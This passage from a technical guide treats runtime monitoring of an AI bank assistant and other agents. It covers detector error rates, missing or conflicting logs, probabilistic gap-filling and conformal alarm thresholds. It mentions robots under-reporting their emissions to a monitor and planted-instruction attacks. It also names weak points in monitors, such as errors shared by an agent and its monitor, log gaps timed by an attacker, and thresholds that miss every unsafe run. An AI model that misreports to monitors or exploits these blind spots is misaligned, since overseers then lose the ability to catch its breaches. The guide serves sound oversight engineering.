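| 1 | 0 ms | Alice | None |
| 2 | 92 ms | Bob | None |
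| 3 | 155 ms | Charlie | Alice's ticket complies |
| 5 | 180 ms | Bob | Bob's ticket at 92 ms leads to a breach |
| 6 | 503 ms | Charlie | Bob's ticket at 180 ms complies |
| 4 | 167 ms | Charlie | Charlie's ticket at 155 ms leads to a breach; the one at 167 ms complies |

The tool can report Bob's breach while record 4 is missing, because nothing in that record could undo the breach. But the tool cannot clear Charlie's ticket at 155 ms, because record 4 might be another ticket from Charlie, and it turns out to be one.

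The method comes from *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2019). It represents each gap in the monitor's knowledge explicitly and gives anything that depends on the gap the value "unknown". The paper proves that filling a gap never reverses a definite verdict. Its prototype handled hundreds of events per second for rules with data such as customer names, which is ample for one assistant. On records already in order, the monitoring tool MonPoly was up to a thousand times faster than the prototype.

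The method relies on timestamps, so differences between clocks can cause errors near a deadline. Basin and colleagues suggest widening the time limit by the largest possible difference. If the payment software's clock and the mail system's clock can differ by up to two seconds, the monitor should allow 10 minutes and 2 seconds before reporting a breach of Rule B.

### Logs that disagree

Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu assume that sources never contradict one another. In practice, the assistant's log may contain a notice at 09:12 while the mail system's complete log contains none. A monitor that simply merged the logs would accept the notice and find no breach.

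The cautious response is to treat it as unknown whether the notice was sent. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* represents incomplete logs this way, marking each basic fact true, false or unknown. The verdict on Rule B then stays "unknown" until somebody finds out which log is wrong. Alternatively, the bank can decide in advance which log to trust for each kind of event. For notices, the mail system's log is the better choice, because the assistant's log may record only an attempt to send.

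A second source can also expose false reports from the first. In an extension of the swarm experiment, the robots under-reported their emissions as 800 bytes in total, within their budget of 900. An independent radio receiver measured 1,200 bytes, so the monitor reported the breach and identified the robots responsible for the false reports. When the researchers jammed the receiver, the monitor's verdict changed to "unknown".

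## Reckoning with unreliable detectors

A monitor for a bank assistant's rule "If the user seems distressed, offer to connect them to a person" needs two detectors, one to decide whether the user is distressed (the trigger) and one to decide whether the assistant made the offer. The monitor raises an alarm when it finds distress and no offer, so a mistake by either detector can cause a false alarm or hide a breach. If the bank knows how often each detector errs, it can work out how many breaches the monitor will catch and how many of its alarms will be real.

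### How the errors combine

The calculation needs six numbers:

- p is the share of occasions on which the trigger occurs.
- b is the share of those on which the agent breaches the rule.
- s is the trigger detector's sensitivity, the share of real triggers it finds.
- f is its false-positive rate, the share of other occasions on which it reports a trigger.
- u is the compliance detector's sensitivity, the share of real compliance it finds.
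- g is its false-positive rate, the share of cases without compliance in which it reports some.

The monitor catches a breach if one detector finds the trigger and the other does not falsely report compliance. If the first detector finds the trigger with probability s, the second falsely reports compliance with probability g, and their errors are independent, the detection rate is s(1 − g).

False alarms have two sources. When the agent obeys the rule, the monitor may detect the trigger but miss the compliance, which adds p(1 − b)s(1 − u) false alarms per occasion. When there is no trigger, the monitor may report one anyway, which adds (1 − p)f(1 − g). The second expression assumes that the agent performs the required act only when the rule applies. An assistant that often offered calm customers a person to talk to would cause fewer false alarms, because the compliance detector would usually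 find the offer.

Suppose the bank has 100,000 conversations, 1% of customers are distressed, and the assistant fails to make the offer to 2% of those customers. The trigger detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 2%, and the compliance detector has a sensitivity of 97% and a false-positive rate of 3%.

| Situation | Conversations | Chance of an alarm | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
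| Distress and no offer (breach) | 20 | 0.95 × 0.97 = 92.15% | 18.4 |
| Distress and an offer | 980 | 0.95 × 0.03 = 2.85% | 27.9 |
| No distress | 99,000 | 0.02 × 0.97 = 1.94% | 1,920.6 |

The monitor catches about 18 of the 20 breaches, but only 0.94% of its about 1,967 alarms are real. A reviewer would have to read 107 flagged conversations, on average, to find one breach. The 92% detection rate and 1.9% false-alarm rate don't reflect how rare breaches are, so both can look good despite this problem.

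### Why false triggers dominate

Almost all the false alarms come from calm customers. The next table changes only the trigger detector's false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate for triggers | False alarms from false triggers | All alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,920.6 | 1,967 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 960.3 | 1,007 | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 96.0 | 142 | 12.9% |
| 0.01% | 9.6 | 56 | 32.9% |
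| 0 | 0 | 46 | 39.8% |

With the original trigger detector, a perfect compliance detector would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 0.94% to 0.95%. At these error rates, false triggers remain the larger source of false alarms until the trigger occurs on about 41% of occasions.

An operator can often tolerate the extra missed breaches that come with a stricter trigger detector. If a stricter setting cut the detector's false-positive rate to 0.1% and its sensitivity to 70%, the monitor would catch about 14 breaches instead of 18 but raise 130 alarms instead of 1,967. Whether the stricter setting is better depends on how serious a missed breach is.

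The bank can avoid most of the problem for Rule B, which requires a notice within ten minutes of a failed transfer. The payment software records whether a transfer failed, so the monitor can read the trigger from a status field and should rarely detect a false trigger.

### When errors are not independent

Correlation between the two detectors can greatly change the number of false alarms while barely affecting detection. The ranges below cover every correlation possible when the individual error rates are held fixed.

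| Situation | Alarms if errors are independent | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | 18.4 | 18.4 to 19 |
| Rule obeyed | 27.9 | 0 to 29.4 |
| No trigger | 1,920.6 | 0 to 1,980 |

False alarms are less common when both detectors make errors on the same conversation. For example, a customer might paste in a story about a call centre that offered to connect a distressed caller to a person. If the trigger detector attributes the caller's distress to the customer, and the compliance detector attributes the call centre's offer to the assistant, the second error prevents the false alarm that the first would have caused.

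A correlation between the monitor's mistakes and the agent's is more dangerous. The table's figures depend on the trigger detector being as good at finding distress in breaches as in other conversations. But if the assistant and the detector run on the same language model, they may miss distress in the same customers. With a sensitivity of 95%, the detector misses 50 of the 1,000 distressed customers. All 20 breaches could involve those customers, in which case the monitor would catch none.

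Shared errors also make a second detector less useful. Suppose the bank reports distress only when two trigger detectors agree, each with the original error rates. If their errors are independent, the false-positive rate falls to 0.04%, the monitor catches 17.5 breaches, and 21% of its alarms are real. If the detectors always make the same mistakes, the second one changes nothing. Asking one model twice has nearly the same result, since the model that judged the flight-booking agent discussed earlier usually repeated its errors.

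Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely, because each check is another chance for one. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the chance of at least one false alarm in n independent checks as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the false-positive rate of each check. If that rate is 5%, the chance is 40.1% for ten checks and 64.2% for twenty. Without the assumption of independence, the chance for ten checks could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. A bank that checks each message for distress should therefore measure false positives per conversation, not per message.

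### What a missing record is worth

Suppose the assistant sends 98% of the notices that Rule B requires on time and never sends the rest, and the log loses 5% of its entries. For 1,000 failed transfers, the possible explanations of a missing notice are:

- The assistant did not send it, which happens 20 times.
- The assistant sent it but the log lost the entry, which happens 0.05 × 980 = 49 times.

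The log therefore lacks 69 notices, and the probability that any one of them is a breach is 20/69, about 29%. This calculation applies Bayes' rule, which weighs each explanation by how often it produces what the monitor observed.

| Notices sent | Log entries lost | Probability that a missing notice is a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 5% | 29% |
| 98% | 0.1% | 95% |
| 90% | 5% | 69% |
| 99.8% | 5% | 4% |

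As the last row shows, the more reliable the assistant is, the more likely a missing notice is due to a logging error. If a bank improves its assistant but not its log, a larger share of its alarms will be false.

The calculation assumes that the log loses entries at random. If a mail-server fault can stop both the assistant from sending a notice and the log from recording it, a missing entry during such a fault is much stronger evidence of a breach. The sequence numbers discussed in the previous section also help, because each of the 49 lost entries leaves a gap in the numbering and an unsent notice does not.

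### When to raise an alarm

Let q be the probability of a breach, given everything the monitor has observed. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the harm that a correct alarm would have prevented, after subtracting the cost of investigating it. Raising an alarm risks an expected cost of (1 − q)F, and staying silent risks qM. The alarm is worthwhile when qM > (1 − q)F, which is the same as:

q > F / (F + M)

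If a needless review costs £5 and a missed breach costs £200, an alarm is worth reviewing when the chance of a breach is above 5/205, or 2.4%. A missing notice with a 29% chance of being a breach is well above that threshold. An average alarm from the distress monitor has only a 0.94% chance, so it is worth reviewing only if a missed breach costs at least 106 times as much as a needless review, or about £530. Failing to help a distressed customer could easily cost more than that. The bank would then have reason to pay for all 1,967 reviews, if it has enough staff to do them.

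F depends on what the alarm does, so the bank should require a much higher probability before suspending the assistant than before looking up one message in the mail system's log.

An operator who can't quantify the harm from a breach can set a limit on false alarms instead. Gao describes two ways to choose a detection threshold. One detects as many unsafe cases as possible while keeping the false-alarm rate within a set limit. The other maximises the benefit of detections minus the costs of false alarms and of running the monitor. These benefits and costs have to reflect how common safe and unsafe cases are, because the detection rate covers only unsafe cases and the false-alarm rate only safe ones.

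### Clock error near a deadline

In the earlier example, the payment software's clock and the mail system's clock can disagree by up to two seconds. If the recorded delay between a failed transfer and its notice is d seconds, the true delay is between d − 2 and d + 2 seconds.

| Recorded delay | Verdict on Rule B |
|---|---|
| Up to 9 min 58 s | No breach |
| More than 9 min 58 s, up to 10 min 2 s | Unknown |
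| More than 10 min 2 s | Breach |

The simpler remedy from earlier, allowing 10 minutes and 2 seconds before reporting a breach, counts the middle row as compliance. It never reports a breach that didn't happen, but it can miss one in which the notice was up to four seconds late.

If the bank needs a probability for the middle row, it has to consider how often notices arrive at each time as well as how often the clocks are wrong. Suppose the assistant sends 1,000 notices one second before the deadline, 10 notices one second after it, and none at other times nearby. The clocks agree 90% of the time, and the recorded delay is two seconds too long in 5% of cases and two seconds too short in another 5%. The log will then contain 59 notices with a recorded delay of 10 minutes and 1 second, of which 50 were on time and 9 were late. A notice with that recorded delay therefore has only a 15% chance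 of being a breach. This matters for software that waits until just before the deadline to send a notice.

A better solution is to use one clock for both times. For example, the mail system could send a receipt to the payment software, which would record when it arrived. Any constant error in the payment software's clock then cancels out when the monitor subtracts one time from the other. The receipt takes time to arrive, so the recorded delay will be slightly too long, and the bank should allow for that.

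Rule A requires an approval in the 24 hours before a transfer. A clock error of two seconds hardly matters at the 24-hour limit, but it can matter when the transfer closely follows the approval. If the user approves a payee and the assistant pays one second later, the error can put the transfer before the approval in the log and make a permitted payment look like a breach.

### Filling a gap from past behaviour

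The calculation for missing records used only an overall rate. A model of how the agent behaves from minute to minute can give a better estimate for a particular gap. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (Bartocci and Grosu, 2013) describes methods for programs that constant monitoring would slow too much. The monitor switches off now and then, and a hidden Markov model estimates what happened while it was off.

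A hidden Markov model is a Markov chain whose states the monitor can't observe. The monitor observes only events, and each state produces each event with a certain probability. Standard algorithms can use complete traces to learn these probabilities and those of moving between states, but an engineer has to choose the number of states.

For Rule B, let the hidden states be "notice outstanding" and "notice sent", and reuse the invented figure of a 30% chance that the assistant sends an outstanding notice in any given minute. A transfer fails at 09:05. The monitor is off from 09:07 to 09:12, and it sees no notice before or after the gap. It can estimate the probability of a breach in three steps:

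1. At 09:07 the notice is certainly outstanding.
2. During the gap there are no observations, so the monitor relies on the transition probabilities alone. After five minutes, the notice is still outstanding with probability 0.7⁵, or 16.8%, and sent with probability 83.2%.
3. From 09:12 to 09:15 the monitor sees no notice. This was certain if the assistant had already sent it, and had probability 0.7³, or 34.3%, if it had not. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the notice is still outstanding is (0.168 × 0.343) / (0.168 × 0.343 + 0.832), or about 6.5%.

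A monitor without probabilities could only have answered "unknown". At the 2.4% threshold calculated above, 6.5% is enough to justify a review.

Other evidence can change the estimate sharply. If the monitor then detects an event that is twenty times as likely when a notice is outstanding, the probability rises from 6.5% to 58%. Bartocci and Grosu also use "peek events", which read part of the program's state at the end of a gap with little overhead. For the assistant, a peek event could be a count of messages in the sent folder.

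Bartocci and Grosu compare three algorithms. The first updates the probabilities exactly, but this often took more than ten times as much computing time as monitoring the events themselves. The second calculates the updates in advance and looks them up in a table. It is fast, but greater accuracy requires a bigger table, and the engineer must know in advance how long gaps are likely to be. The third, particle filtering, tracks many simulated copies of the program and repeatedly shifts them towards states that explain the latest event. More copies give a more accurate estimate but require more computation. They give no accuracy figures for any of the three.

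All three assume that gaps in the log are unrelated to what happens during them. This is reasonable when the monitor switches itself off to save time. But if an attacker can choose when to interrupt the log, the interruption is evidence of misconduct, and a model trained on ordinary behaviour will underestimate the risk.

### When the probabilities are uncertain

A hidden Markov model needs a probability for every step, but some are impossible to estimate. A bank may know how often its mail server fails without knowing how often an attacker will plant an instruction in an email. Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021), in *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, let an engineer leave such steps open. A Markov decision process combines steps that have known probabilities with choices that have none, and their monitor assumes the worst about the choices. For an observed trace τ, it calculates:

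R(τ) = max over σ of Σ Pr(π | τ, σ) · r(π)

σ is one way of making all the open choices, π is a hidden path the system may have taken, and r(π) is the risk in the path's final state, such as the probability of a crash within the next ten steps. The monitor raises an alarm if R(τ) exceeds a threshold. In the main example, a plane is about to land while a maintenance vehicle moves near the runway. The plane's sensors report the vehicle's position with known error rates, but nobody can give a probability for where the driver will go next.

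The usual method, filtering, updates the probabilities of the hidden states after each observation. With open choices, filtering has to keep a separate set of probabilities for each relevant combination of choices. Junges and colleagues construct systems with 2n + 1 states that require 2ⁿ sets. Dropping small probabilities to save memory isn't safe, because a later observation may be possible only in a state the monitor has dropped. Their alternative, which takes polynomial time, lays out all the paths of the same length as the trace, sends those that contradict the observations back to the start, and calculates the highest probability of reaching a bad outcome.

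In tests with a limit of one second per observation, neither method was always better. On an airport model with 41,820 states, filtering finished none of 50 traces, while the new method finished all 50 up to 100 observations. On a model where one robot must avoid another, filtering finished all 50 traces of 500 observations, while the new method finished 45.

Both methods start from a model that somebody has already written. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) learns one from sample runs and gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single value. The ranges are wide for rarely visited states and shrink as samples accumulate. The monitor reports the highest risk possible within these ranges, so it never reports less risk than a monitor with the true model would, as long as the ranges contain the true probabilities.

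In one collision test, an ordinary hidden Markov model underestimated the risk in almost half the traces, while the model with ranges almost always overestimated it. The difference was greatest in situations that the training runs had rarely reached. In one test, the model with ranges took 20 milliseconds per estimate, compared with 1.8 for the ordinary model. The guarantee holds only if the engineer identifies the right states. In a simple board-game test that withheld some of the variables, the monitor underestimated some risks. On the largest models tested, no method came close to the ideal.

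*Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) builds a small automaton that provably raises an alarm exactly when the probability of an unsafe state is above a threshold. The automaton takes little compute to run, but checking that it is correct is coNP-hard, so it can take a very long time for large models.

*ProbGuard*, discussed earlier as a way to predict breaches, shows the risk of learning a model from little data. It handles rules of the same form as Rule B, in which a trigger requires a response within a fixed number of steps. For the driving tests, the researchers trained each model on 30 traces, but they would have needed between 185 and 1,016 to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the estimated probability was within 10 percentage points of the truth.

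| Intervene when the estimated chance of a violation exceeds | Safe driving runs flagged |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 30% | 100% |

The middle row suggests the probabilities were badly wrong for those runs. With accurate probabilities, at least half the runs that crossed a 50% threshold would end in a violation. For 75% of safe runs to cross it, at least 43% of all runs would have to end in violations. The 70% threshold still gave warning of every violation in the seven test scenarios, 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead. An operator can therefore use such a score to rank situations by risk, but should test it on ordinary runs before putting it into a cost formula.

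*ProbGuard* had a clearer benefit on household tasks. An agent running on GPT-4o-mini behaved unsafely in 40.6% of runs without a monitor. Stopping the agent whenever the estimated chance of a violation exceeded 10% cut this to 2.6%, but task completion fell from 59.4% to 10.4%. When the agent was warned at the same threshold instead, 14.1% of runs were unsafe and it completed 47.7% of tasks.

When no probabilities are available, a monitor can still give more information than "unknown". Ferrando and Malvone's monitor, which allows for facts it cannot tell apart, has six verdicts. Besides true, false, permanently undefined and wholly unknown, it can report that it will never find the rule violated or that it will never find it satisfied. These last two verdicts don't give the probability of a breach, so an operator can't compare them with a cost threshold, but can stop waiting for the answer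 that has been ruled out.

### Guarantees on the false-alarm rate

Since 2025, several researchers have set alarm thresholds with conformal methods, which limit false alarms without a model of the agent. These methods need a score for each run and a set of past runs labelled as safe. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) use a second model to score an output for safety at each step. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold.

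To keep the false-alarm rate at or below ε, they choose the highest threshold for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε, where n is the number of safe past runs and k is how many of them would have raised an alarm. With 99 safe runs and a 5% limit, the threshold can flag at most four. With fewer than 19 safe runs, no useful threshold meets the limit. The guarantee is an average over the possible sets of past runs, so a bank with an unlucky set could exceed 5%. A stricter version makes this unlikely but needs more data. Gao calculates that a 5% limit with 95% confidence requires at least 59 independent safe cases.

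The guarantee requires the old and new runs to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. An update to the agent's model or a new type of customer can break this condition. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which uses a similar method to detect failures in robots, relies on the same assumption even though data from unfamiliar tasks isn't available when the threshold is set. Gao found a clear failure on AgentDojo, the set of planted-instruction attacks described earlier, where thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced between 18.7% and 20.0% on new cases.

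A limit on false alarms also doesn't guarantee that a monitor will detect breaches. *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for agents that plan machine maintenance, stays within its limit even when the underlying predictor is poor, but it detects less. Schirmer and colleagues measured this effect on mathematical reasoning, with a false-alarm limit of about 30%. Their monitor caught more than 90% of wrong solutions when it used scores from a dedicated model, but only about half when it used the generating model's own confidence. In conversations where people tried to provoke harmful answers, a general safety model caught fewer than 80% of the failures.

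An overall measure of quality can hide this weakness. One of Gao's monitors reads the internal activations of a language-model agent to predict whether it will carry out a planted instruction. Its AUROC was 0.92, meaning a randomly chosen unsafe run scored higher than a randomly chosen safe run 92% of the time. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe run. Typical unsafe runs scored higher than typical safe ones, but the highest-scoring safe runs pushed the threshold too high.

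When breaches are rare, a detector may stay within its guaranteed false-alarm limit and still raise too many false alarms. In the distress example, a 5% limit would allow about 5,000 false alarms for 20 breaches. A 0.1% limit would allow about 100, but establishing it with 95% confidence would take at least 2,995 independent safe conversations.

### How little a small test can establish

The error rates in all these calculations have to come from tests, and a test of a conditional rule contains few useful cases. If distress occurs in 1% of conversations and the assistant breaches the rule in 2% of those, a random sample of 10,000 conversations contains about 100 where the rule applies and about two breaches. The chance that the sample contains no breaches is 13.5%.

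The table shows what the bank could conclude if the sample contained the expected number of breaches and the monitor caught every one. The last column is the exact 95% confidence interval for the detection rate.

| Conversations tested | Triggered cases | Breaches | Interval if the monitor catches all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 2 | 15.8% to 100% |
| 50,000 | 500 | 10 | 69.2% to 100% |
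| 100,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 83.2% to 100% |
| 500,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 96.4% to 100% |

If the monitor caught 18 of 20 breaches, as in the worked case, the interval for its detection rate would run from 68.3% to 98.8%, so the bank could not tell whether the monitor misses one breach in eighty or nearly one in three.

The same caution applies to an agent with a clean record. Two rules mentioned earlier had no violations in the 456 and 181 runs where they applied. If those runs were independent, the true violation rates could still be as high as 0.7% and 1.6%, at 95% confidence.

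Gathering evidence from staged breaches takes less work than random sampling. The bank can take recorded conversations in which the assistant made the offer, remove the offer, and run the monitor on the result. If the monitor caught 36 out of 36, the lower end of the interval for its detection rate would be just over 90%. The cases must be independent, so 36 versions of one conversation would not do. Staged breaches may also be easier to detect than real ones, especially if real breaches tend to occur when the customer's distress is hard to recognise.

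False triggers need a separate test on calm customers. In the worked case, false triggers would remain the main source of false alarms unless the trigger detector's false-positive rate fell below about 0.03%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, the bank would need about 10,000 calm conversations with no false triggers. Calm conversations are plentiful, but someone has to confirm that the customers were calm.
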